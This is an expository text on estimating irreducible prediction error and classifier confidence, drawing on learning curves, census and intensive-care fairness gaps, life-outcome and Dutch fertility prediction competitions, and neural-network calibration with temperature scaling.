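The main weakness of the method is that c is hard to estimate. In the example, each fourfold increase in n multiplies the fall in error by the same ratio, r. If e is the last measured error and d the last fall, the falls still to come add up to d × r/(1 − r), so

c = e − d × r/(1 − r).

For the first group, the errors of 20%, 15% and 12.5% give r = 0.5 and a floor of 10%, which is correct. But a test on 1,000 people measures an error rate near 12.5% with a standard error of about one percentage point. If the third error were measured as 11.5%, the estimated floor would be 3%, which suggests collecting more patients. If it were measured as 13.5%, the estimated floor would be 13%, which suggests that more patients would barely help.

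A curve that is falling slowly is also easy to mistake for one that has reached its floor. Halving the first term takes four times as many examples if b is 0.5, but 1,024 times as many if b is 0.1. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that exponents are small in problems with many features, so doubling the sample brings little gain. Chen and colleagues tested their extrapolations on synthetic data with known noise, using samples of 32 to about 131,000 examples. They used the result to illustrate how hard the floor is to recover.

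Some curves don't have the assumed shape. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, assembled learning curves for 265 data sets and found that about 14% of the curves significantly broke the usual pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. In some, the error rose for a while as examples were added, and in others it rose and never recovered. Fitted formulas did worse on these curves. The problem affects 3.0% of curves for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, the two algorithms that matter most below, but 38% for linear discriminant analysis, another standard method.

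### Who earns more than $50,000

Chen and colleagues first applied the method to a widely used data set of 32,561 people from the US census. They used 105 features, including education, age and marital status, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their main classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They left out gender as a feature. In preliminary tests, training separate classifiers for men and women had made both worse, because each had fewer examples to learn from.

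Among people who earned more than $50,000, the classifier missed 38.8% of the men and 44.8% of the women. The gap between these false negative rates fell by 40% as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and its floor with unlimited data is estimated from the fitted curves at about 4 percentage points. Even at that floor, the classifier could still miss a large share of high earners in both groups.

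By contrast, collecting data on more people would not narrow the gap in false positive rates between men and women. The classifier wrongly predicted that 11.1% of lower-earning men earned above $50,000, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. The extrapolated gap for unlimited data was about 8 points.

Chen and colleagues estimated the Bayes error to find out how much of the difference was noise. They used nearest neighbours, the people in the data with the most similar features. If q is the true frequency of high earners among people with given features, two people with those features fall into different classes with probability 2q(1 − q). The Bayes error for those features is the smaller of q and 1 − q, and 2q(1 − q) is always between one and two times that value. With enough data, a classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's class therefore has an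 error of at most twice the Bayes error. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) restates this result, which is from Cover and Hart (1967). The observed nearest-neighbour error is thus an upper bound on the Bayes error, and half of it is a lower bound.

The nearest-neighbour bounds on the Bayes error were 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women. These ranges don't overlap, which suggests that noise accounts for much of the difference in overall error. The exact values are less reliable. With 105 features, the nearest neighbour may not be very near, and another method in the same paper put the Bayes error for men between 0.001 and 0.040, entirely below the nearest-neighbour range, so at least one of these ranges is wrong. However, every estimation method in the paper gave a higher Bayes error for men than for women.

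Part of the explanation is that only about 10% of women in the data earned over $50,000, compared with 30% of men, so "no" is a safer guess for a woman. Given these shares and the false negative rates, a "no" is right about 95% of the time for a woman and 84% for a man. The classifier should therefore be less confident in a "no" for a man. The false negative rates alone would suggest the opposite, because the classifier misses a larger share of the women who earn over $50,000.

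The gap between women and men was largest among managers and executives, who make up 12% of the sample. The classifier missed 41.2% of the high-earning women in these jobs and 15.7% of the high-earning men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in all other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that splitting "manager" into finer categories could help. That would mean occupation was recorded too coarsely. The paper did not test finer categories, and the classifier also had fewer high-earning women than men to learn from.

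### Who dies in intensive care

The second data set contained the clinical notes of 25,879 adults who had spent more than 48 hours in intensive care at a Boston hospital. About 14% of them died in hospital. A logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the features, used the 10,000 most frequent words in the notes from the first 48 hours to predict which patients would die.

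Error rates differed between the five self-reported ethnic groups, but not in the order that sample size would suggest. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although there were only 832 of them and White patients made up 71% of the sample. Mortality explains some of the differences, because the group recorded as "Other" had both the highest error and the highest mortality (18.4%). It doesn't explain why Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates, since their mortality was similar (10.9% and 10.3%).

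Chen and colleagues then used an algorithm that groups words that occur together into topics, and calculated the error for each ethnic group within each topic. For patients whose notes mentioned tumours and metastases, the error was 12% for Hispanic patients, 19% for white patients, 22% for Asian patients, 25% for Black patients and 30% for patients in the "Other" group. For heart patients, the error ranged from about 5% to 20% across the groups.

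Larger training samples did not reliably lower the error for cancer patients, so the paper recommends collecting more features for them, such as laboratory results and a more detailed history. That is plausible, since notes from two days may contain little information about how far a cancer has progressed, but the evidence is weak. The whole data set included only 583 Asian patients. About 117 of them, a fifth, were in the test set each time, and only some of those had cancer. With so few people, it is hard to tell whether the error has stopped falling or is still falling slowly. Nobody tested whether adding laboratory results would lower it.

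Results from a third data set, of 13,244 book reviews, suggested collecting more examples instead. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and predictions of the star rating had a mean squared error of 0.36 for those books and 0.22 for books by men. Adding reviews of books by women sharply reduced the error for them, and the fitted floors were nearly equal, at 0.0011 and 0.0013. Floors this low are hard to believe, because they would mean that a model trained on enough reviews could predict the star rating almost exactly from the words alone.

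A single accuracy figure for the whole population hides these differences. A hospital that uses the average error as the uncertainty for every patient will overstate its confidence for many cancer patients, and the reviewers' site would do the same for books by women. The warnings should also differ, because more reviews should raise confidence for the books, whereas a doctor reading a prediction about a cancer patient should probably check the laboratory results, which the classifier was never given.

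### Estimating the Bayes error directly

If the true frequency q were known for each case, we could calculate the Bayes error directly instead of extrapolating a curve. With two classes, it is the average of the smaller of q and 1 − q. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies what happens when q has to be replaced by a substitute, such as the share of people who assign a picture to a class.

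They took 10,000 small pictures, each labelled by about 50 people, and divided them into animals and everything else. The votes implied a Bayes error above the 0.05% error rate that a neural network had achieved on the same pictures, so the estimate was too high. The people had voted on pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while whoever chose the original labels seems to have done so before the shrinking. Since the network could classify the small pictures almost perfectly, they still contained the information needed, but the people missed some of it.

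Recalibrating the votes against the original labels brought the estimates down to reasonable values. But Ushio and colleagues show that calibration alone does not make the estimate accurate. If a calibrated classifier ignores its features and gives a probability of 50% every time, the formula gives a Bayes error of 50%, even if the two classes are perfectly separable and the true Bayes error is zero. With any calibrated classifier's probabilities, the formula gives that classifier's own error rate, which leaves open whether a better classifier could make fewer errors with the same features.

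Their preferred correction, isotonic calibration, sorts the cases by the original score and replaces the scores with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the labels. They prove that the estimate converges to the Bayes error if the scores rank the cases correctly. They also apply it to 32,829 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using the reviewers' average score and the final decision, and interpret the result as the error of an ideal reviewer. This interpretation is correct only if the score ranks the papers exactly by their chance of acceptance. Otherwise, the estimate is closer to the lowest error possible for someone who sees only the score.

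Even a correct estimate doesn't show what causes the floor. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) lists mislabelled examples and measurement noise among the reasons classes overlap. If a hospital has recorded some deaths wrongly, it needs to correct its records, because adding patients or laboratory tests won't fix those errors.

### What another measurement is worth

A more direct approach is to take the additional measurement for some people and see how much it helps. Zhang, Ma and Zhu (2026) do this in *Is It Worth Collecting Additional Covariates?* for numerical predictions, where a wide interval indicates low confidence. They measure how much the extra features reduce the half-width of the interval needed to contain 90% of outcomes, and test whether the reduction exceeds a threshold that represents the cost of collecting those features.

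In a US health survey of 5,287 people, the task was to predict blood glucose two hours after a sugary drink, starting from thirteen cheap features such as age, weight and family history. Adding a fasting glucose test narrowed the prediction interval by around 10 mg/dL on each side for older and heavier people, but by little for young adults of normal weight. For comparison, impaired tolerance starts at 140 mg/dL and the diabetic range at 200 mg/dL. Adding insulin and blood fat measurements brought no detectable improvement for anyone. A clinic can therefore use the features it already has to decide whether a blood test is worth its price for a particular patient.

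Learning error in the two fitted models distorts the widths, which makes them harder to compare. In one set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues tested how often methods declared a worthwhile gain when the true gain only equalled the threshold. The intended rate was 5%, but a straightforward method declared one in 22% of trials with 16,000 examples, and this rate had risen with the sample size. Their corrected method stayed close to 5%.

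Sometimes the choice is between more people and better measurements of the same people. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) predicted cognitive scores from brain scans. With 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, while extending the scans to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40. In the paper's model, one part of the uncertainty shrinks with the number of people and another with the number of people multiplied by the scanning time. Adding people reduces both parts, but longer scans reduce only the second, so the benefit of longer scans levels off sooner.

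The choice between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer also depends on cost, because each new participant has to be recruited and tested. Reaching a given accuracy cost 22% less with 30-minute scans than with 10-minute scans, on average over nine data sets. For a budget of $1 million and scans at $500 an hour, Ooi and colleagues calculate that the best scanning time is about 35 minutes if each participant costs another $500, and about 160 minutes if each costs another $5,000.

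The source of the additional people also matters. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) compares a cheap source of examples with one that costs four times as much per person but more closely resembles the target population. The cheap source gives lower error at first because the same budget buys more examples. Its error then levels off because the sample differs from the target population. A missing feature can make a learning curve level off in the same way, but here the remedy is to recruit different people.

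## School grades and births: what more data did for predictions about people's lives

Social scientists have compared the value of data on more people with the value of more measurements of each person on a much larger scale, in competitions to predict what happens in people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used records of American children from birth to age 9 to predict how the children and their families were doing when the children were 15.

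The records came from a study of several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000, which oversampled births to unmarried mothers. Researchers questioned parents, teachers and later the children, and tested the children's cognitive development, which gave 12,942 features per family. The teams received the age-15 outcomes of 2,121 families to train their models. The organisers used another 530 families to give feedback during the competition and tested the final models on 1,591 more.

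Three of the six outcomes were numerical: the child's school grades, the child's grit and the household's material hardship. The other three were yes-or-no questions about whether the family had been evicted, whether an adult had been laid off and whether an adult had taken part in job training.

### What an R-squared of 0.19 means

The organisers scored the predictions by R-squared on the unseen families:

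R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from predicting the training average for everyone).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. A model can score below 0 on new families if it has learned patterns that exist only in its training sample. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) lists best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit and between 0.03 and 0.05 for the three yes-or-no outcomes.

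A score of 0.19 means that the best model for grades still had 81% of the squared error that comes from predicting the average grade for every child. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the model's typical error was only about 10% smaller. If predicting the average is typically off by 0.7 of a grade point, the model is off by 0.63.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the R-squared of a calibrated model equals the variance of its stated probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p is the outcome's overall frequency. A low R-squared therefore means that the probabilities mostly stay close to p. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) reports training-data frequencies of 21% for layoffs, 23% for job training and 6% for evictions. With an R-squared of 0.05, the standard deviation of the probabilities would be 9 percentage points for layoffs and 5 for evictions. A calibrated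 classifier would then answer "no layoff" for almost every family, usually with a confidence between 70% and 88%. For evictions it would answer "no" with a confidence of around 94%, which is about the share of families who were not evicted.

The best models also predicted only slightly better than a simple baseline, a regression on four variables chosen by an expert. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the team's technique. The features may have lacked something important about the difficult families. A shortage of examples could also have made the teams fail on the same cases, because they had all learned from the same 2,121 families.

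To check whether the Challenge's six outcomes were unusually difficult to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, predicted 484 outcomes for the same families when the children were 15, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones the models typically did little better than a simple procedure. On the original six outcomes, this automated search did about as well as the best teams in the Challenge. Better algorithms may still exist outside the thousands of standard ones in the search.

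### Children whose grades nobody expected

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes through 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, none of which had been in the training sample. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well.

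Two researchers took part in each interview. The one who led it did not know the child's grades, which reduced the risk of steering the conversation towards an explanation for them. The other knew the grades and could ask further questions at the end.

Lundberg and colleagues divide squared prediction error into irreducible error and learning error, as in the bird example. Irreducible error arises when children with identical answers to all 12,942 questions later get different grades. A model has to predict the same grade for all these children, and its best prediction is their average grade. The interviews suggested three reasons why such children's grades differ.

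Some important events happened after the last survey. Bella's parents had married soon after her birth and both had steady jobs, and the model predicted an average grade of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4. Then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school, and her average at 15 was 1.50. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. But in the term the survey covered, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported an average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

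No survey that stopped at age 9 could have recorded either event. A later survey could have, and a prediction updated every year could have taken them into account. Charles's case also suggests changing the outcome being predicted, since an average over several years would depend less on one bad term.

Other features existed before age 9, but nobody had asked about them. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her enrol in a better school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04, but hers was 3.75. A question about who else looked after the child might have improved the prediction.

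The third reason is coarse measurement. At age 9, Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. On this question, her data were the same as those of every other child who chose that answer. The model predicted a grade average of 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25.

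These accounts are plausible, but they can't show how much of the total error each reason explains. People who look back on a bad year can usually find a cause for it, but a feature improves predictions only if it helps separate children with different grades in general. Each child's error may also be partly reducible. Nobody knows the average grade of all children with exactly Bella's answers, so part of the gap between 3.06 and 1.50 may be learning error.

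Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The details that mattered differed from one family to the next. One boy had a wealthy family from another state as mentors, and another boy's landlord built him a gym in the basement. Covering all such possibilities would take a very large number of extra survey questions.

### More features need more families

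Adding questions also creates a problem, because each one multiplies the number of possible sets of answers. In an earlier version of the paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if all 12,942 features were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible sets of answers, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Like the white bird, almost every new family would have a combination of features that doesn't appear in the training data.

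Suppose an expert reduces the list to 1,000 features and assumes that they simply add up, except that any two may also interact. For example, a parent's job loss may matter more in a family with no savings. The model then needs one number for each feature and one for each pair:

1,000 + (1,000 × 999)/2 = 500,500.

That is about 236 numbers for every family in the training sample. A learning algorithm can set most of them to zero, but it must learn which ones from the same 2,121 families. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone knows enough about how lives unfold to choose them in advance.

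More features can therefore lower the irreducible error and raise the learning error at the same time. Ordinary linear regression shows how the balance depends on the number of families. If the features follow bell curves, a regression with k features and n families has an expected squared error of about

irreducible error × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1).

The table uses invented values for the irreducible error, as a share of the error from predicting the average. Adding features lowers it from 0.82 to 0.70.

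| Features | Irreducible error | Total error, 2,121 families | Total error, 100,000 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 0.71 |

With 2,121 families, going from 10 to 100 features hardly changes the result, and a regression with 1,000 features does worse than predicting the average for everyone. With 100,000 families, the regression with 1,000 features is clearly the best. It overtakes the one with 100 features at about 8,900 families. The table also shows that extra families barely improve the regression with 10 features, because it already predicts nearly as well as it can with those features.

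Modern methods limit the damage by ignoring or shrinking weak effects, but they don't remove the trade-off. Cantrell and colleagues had more than 15,000 features and let each of their models use at most 50. They also removed features that applied to very few families, because accidental correlations between these features and the outcome tended to make the predictions worse. Some of the discarded features may well have mattered a great deal to those families.

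Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to be easier when a few features contain most of the information, as when last year's value is a good guide to this year's, or when the prediction is for only a short time ahead, perhaps a day. They expect low accuracy for most predictions about people's lives. Government and company records could cover far more people than a survey can, but Lundberg and colleagues warn that the features in such records may be less useful.

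### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A Dutch competition called PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) tested this directly. Researchers predicted the same outcome from a small, detailed survey and from government registers covering the whole population (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). The teams could use information up to the end of 2020 to predict which people aged 18 to 45 in 2020 would have a new child, biological or adopted, between 2021 and 2023.

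The survey is a long-running panel in which the same people answer questions about health, work, money, relationships, personality and values. It gave the teams more than 30,000 variables, including whether people wanted children and how soon. But many members had left the panel, and the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 people. The registers covered about 5.9 million people. They contained records of income, education, jobs, benefits, housing and partnerships, some going back to 1995, and links to relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. They did not include health records or anything about people's wishes.

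In the survey part, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 valid models. Twelve teams then submitted 11 models using the register data, working in a secure computing environment.

The organisers ranked the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one, and recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model needs both to be high to score well. The table shows the best model for each source, with R-squared calculated from the models' predicted probabilities.

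| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples with known outcome | About 4 million | 987 |
| People in the final test | More than 1 million | 395 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| R-squared | 0.35 | 0.53 |

When the register model predicted that someone would have a child, it was right only slightly more than half the time. These figures imply that its "no" predictions were right about 93% of the time, compared with 85% for predicting "no" for everyone. A "yes" from this model therefore deserves much less confidence than a "no". The survey model's "yes" and "no" predictions were each right about 91% of the time.

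The same team won both parts with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small trees. More complex methods did no better. One team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of events. Another fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on short biographies. Both scored 0.57. The second team attributed its score mainly to the boosted-tree prediction it had included in each biography.

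For comparison, the organisers used a simple logistic regression based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. It scored 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey, about a third of the best scores. The gap looks larger than it is, because the organisers had this regression predict a child only at a probability of 50% or more, while the winning team chose its register threshold to maximise F1. R-squared on the registers still rose considerably, from 0.15 to 0.35.

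A second simple model used only people's answers about whether and when they hoped to have a child. It scored 0.64 on the survey, and 38% of the submitted models did better.

### Is the survey really better than the registers?

F1 depends on how common the outcome is, so 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable. Missing answers made the survey's birth rate too high, because the organisers knew the outcome for people who reported a new baby before leaving the panel but not for people who left without reporting one.

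Sivak and colleagues corrected this in two steps. They first looked up missing outcomes in the registers, which enlarged the survey's training sample to 1,688 people and lowered its birth rate to 15%. The retrained model scored 0.68. They then randomly removed people who had had a child from the test group until its birth rate was also 15%, which lowered the score to 0.63. That is still above 0.59, but its confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.69, so the comparison is inconclusive.

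A fairer test was to run both models on the same people. In the survey's test group, the register model had a mean squared error of 0.12 and the survey model had 0.09, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.05 for the difference. The survey model may have benefited from training on members of the same panel, who are not perfectly typical of the Dutch population. Even so, the register model, trained on around 4 million examples, did no better than one trained on fewer than 2,000 people.

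### Fewer people or fewer features

Sivak and colleagues also varied the number of people and the features. They retrained the best register model on random samples of different sizes. With a sample as small as the survey's, the model's F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Beyond about 100,000 people, adding more improved F1 only marginally, although the full sample was about forty times that size.

The survey model improved little beyond about 1,000 people, but this is weaker evidence because the curve ended at 1,688, less than double that number.

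Removing the questions about wanting children had a larger effect. The best survey model fell from 0.76 to 0.65, about the same score as the simple model that used only those questions. Another team's model, which used all the variables from the last four years, fell from 0.71 to 0.54 even though it still had thousands of other features. One possible answer to these questions was that the person or their partner was already pregnant, so part of the survey's advantage presumably came from people who knew they were expecting a baby.

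The last set of experiments gave the survey model the register model's probability as an extra feature. This raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 for a version of the survey model trained without some additional older data. To find out why, Sivak and colleagues restricted the register model to features that the survey also contained. The survey model did not improve when the register model was trained on 1,600, 50,000 or 500,000 people, but its F1 rose to 0.65 when the register model was trained on about 4 million. Allowing the register model all the register features raised F1 to 0.68. Both the additional people and the additional features seem to have helped, but the test group had only a few hundred people, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance.

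Sivak and colleagues conclude that having too few examples is not the main reason births are hard to predict. Combining the best models did not help either, and the top five register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. They add that a large sample might help more with richer features or with models not used in PreFer, and that their conclusions about algorithms may not hold with more computing power.

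The first of these caveats follows from the trade-off between features and families. The winning register model used about 100 hand-picked variables, and such a model may stop improving at 100,000 people because it has already learned what it can from those variables. With detailed health or genetic data added, the larger sample might become useful again. The transformer used much longer life histories and did no better, which is evidence against this, but it was only one attempt.

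The register model's low confidence comes mainly from missing features, as with the brown birds. Adding another million Dutch residents to the data would help little, but asking people whether they want a child would probably help a great deal.

### How much is chance

Even a model given everyone's plans would make mistakes. To have a baby within three years, a couple needs to conceive in roughly the first 27 months. The probability of that is 1 − 0.97^27, or 56%, for a couple with a 3% chance of conceiving in any month, and 94% for a couple with a 10% chance. Some pregnancies also end in miscarriage. Couples with identical records and wishes can therefore have different outcomes.

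Sivak and colleagues simulated births to estimate the best score any model could achieve. They created an artificial population with the ages, partnerships and intentions of real survey members. Partnered people who wanted a child within three years tried continuously, and whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth depended on chance. Partnered people who did not want a child had one only if their contraception failed. People without a partner had no children. The researchers then used a logistic regression to predict the simulated births from each person's age, partnership and intention.

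The highest possible F1 depends heavily on how many births result from contraceptive failure. If 1% do, it is about 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. About 17% of births in the Netherlands are unplanned. If random contraceptive failure caused all of them, the limits would be 0.86 and 0.88, and no model could identify more than about 83% of the people who had a child.

The best survey model scored 0.76, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of its error. Its precision of 91% matched the simulated limit, but its recall fell short. It missed 34% of the people who had a child, while the simulated model missed between 2% and 17%. Missing features, learning error and other kinds of chance all contribute to the difference, and the simulation can't show how much each contributes.

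The limit itself may be too high or too low. Real people change their minds, lose partners and postpone trying to conceive, but nobody in the simulation does, so real births are harder to predict. But genes or the environment may explain some of the differences in how easily people conceive, and better data could make these differences predictable. Sivak and colleagues think their limit is more likely too high. They accept that some of what they count as chance may really be lack of knowledge, but the missing information, such as events inside cells in a particular month, will probably never be available.

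### Irreducible with which information?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such error irreducible. An outcome that is hard to predict from one set of features may be easy to predict from another. Lundberg and colleagues showed that grades were hard to predict from a particular survey with the methods of the time, but Yan and Rahal think "life trajectories may be trivial to predict in the future". They worry that people who consider the error irreducible will give up on policies that could use better predictions to prevent harm.

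Yan and Rahal divide the error more finely. Part comes from a model that doesn't capture the true relationship, part from measuring the outcome badly, part from missing or badly measured features, and the rest from genuine randomness. Researchers could in principle reduce all of these except the randomness. But nobody can measure the randomness directly, because what looks random today may depend on something nobody has thought to record. Yan and Rahal therefore hold that nobody can say how predictable an outcome will eventually become, or how close researchers already are to the limit.

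Their examples of new information include epigenetic data, which describe chemical changes that affect how genes work, and essays that people wrote as children. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) supports the second example. Language models given childhood essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. The essays came from people born in Britain in 1958, so they existed for decades before anyone had a good way to turn them into features. Results from this generation may not apply to children today, according to the paper.

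The objection barely affects the definition of irreducible error. Lundberg and colleagues already define it relative to a given task and say that changing the task can reduce it. The objection has more force against their expectation that low accuracy will remain normal for tasks based on long-running surveys, because interviews with 40 families cannot establish that for kinds of data that do not yet exist.

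Yan and Rahal nevertheless accept that some outcomes may be random and that some data may be impossible to collect. They also agree that predicting further ahead is harder. More data from Bella's first nine years might have revealed a risk to her father's health, if there was one, but not his death. In PreFer, the best register model identified fewer of the people whose babies were born later in the three years, with the steepest fall in the first few months.

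The objection also gives no reason to raise a classifier's confidence now. Suppose that 60% of children with certain records at age 9 later finish school, and that an undiscovered feature would divide them into a larger group in which 95% finish and a smaller one in which 5% do. A future classifier with this feature could be 95% confident in its prediction for every child. Today's classifier lacks the feature, so it would be overconfident if it gave them all a 95% chance of finishing. It should report 60% for each child, even if the outcome is almost perfectly predictable in principle.

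The objection should change how a system describes its low confidence. For example, "60%, based on records up to age 9" is accurate and shows that later information could change the figure, whereas "Nobody can predict whether this child will finish school" claims too much. The message for the Dutch register model could be more specific, because researchers already know one important missing feature. If the model gives a woman a 55% chance of having a child within three years, the message should add that the model has no data on whether she wants one.

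## Image classifiers: why neural networks stay confident with little data, and how ensembles correct it

The classifier in the bird example could lower its confidence for yellow birds because it had counted the yellow birds in its training data. Neural networks, the standard tool for classifying images, don't keep such a count. A neural network passes a picture's pixel values through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labelled examples. The last layer produces a score for each class, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The formula does not depend on how many training pictures resembled the new one.

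### From scores to probabilities

The formula is called softmax. If the scores for K classes are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

P(k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 2 for species A, 1 for species B and 0 for species C. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of species A is 7.39/11.11, or 67%. Only the gaps between the scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result. With two classes, a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

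Multiplying all the scores by the same number keeps the classes in the same order but changes the confidence. The last two columns show the logarithmic loss, which most networks are trained to minimise.

| Scores | Species A | Species B | Species C | Loss if the bird is A | Loss if the bird is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.14 | 2.14 |
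| 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.007 | 5.01 |

If a training photograph is labeled species A, giving A the largest possible score minimizes the loss on that photograph, but it also maximizes the loss on a new bird that looks the same and belongs to species B.

### Why training keeps raising the confidence

A network given only colour learns to assign each species a probability of 50% for brown birds, because half the brown birds in the sample belong to each species. A large network trained on photographs, however, can usually find some detail that separates every training picture of species A from every one of species B, even if the detail has nothing to do with the species. Once it classifies every training picture correctly, larger scores always reduce the training loss, so training pushes the probabilities it assigns to its predictions towards 1. This happens whether the sample has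 too few examples or the pictures lack a feature that distinguishes the species.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give this explanation for the overconfidence of the image classifiers of their time in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They also explain why engineers tolerated the overconfidence. They trained a 110-layer network on small pictures in 100 classes, and during one stage of training its error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its logarithmic loss on those pictures got worse, so somebody who cared only about naming the right class would have kept training.

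Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits this process. Like the imaginary birds in Laplace's rule, it stops a few examples from producing extreme probabilities. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty, well beyond the point where accuracy was best. They also found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, though they did not claim to have proved that these relationships are causal.

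### Measuring and correcting the overconfidence

To measure miscalibration, Guo and colleagues sorted a network's predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. If every prediction has 90% confidence and 80% are correct, the error is 10%.

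The table gives some of their results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures of animals and objects in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection in 1,000 classes.

| Pictures | Training pictures per class | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | about 60,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,500 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,300 | 5.5% | 1.9% |
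| CIFAR-100 | 450 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| 200 bird species | 30 | 9.2% | 1.9% |

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results use the same type of network and the same number of pictures. Calibration error is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many examples per class, as one would expect if small samples cause overconfidence. But distinguishing 100 classes is also harder than distinguishing 10. The results for the bird pictures don't fit the pattern either, though that network had already been trained on ImageNet, which may have made up for some of the missing examples. An older five-layer network had a calibration error of only 4.9% on CIFAR-100, although it was less accurate.

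Temperature scaling, the correction in the last column, divides all scores by one number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 87% to 67%. The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled pictures held back from training. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change.

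More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, for example, recombines the scores of all the classes. For 200 bird species, that means fitting 40,200 numbers to 2,897 held-back pictures. It raised the calibration error from 9.2% to 21.1%, so a correction can itself be overconfident when it is learned from too few examples.

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) cites these measurements to support the claim that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training. The guide also describes the 2017 finding as covering transformers, an architecture that many current image models use, but the image networks that Guo and colleagues tested were all convolutional, an older design. Their percentages are therefore more useful for explaining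 the problem than for predicting how overconfident a particular model is in 2026, which a developer has to measure on held-back pictures.

### Confidence far from the training data

Pictures held back for testing usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so results on them are weak evidence of how the network handles kinds of input it has never seen. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network can approach 100% confidence on such inputs.

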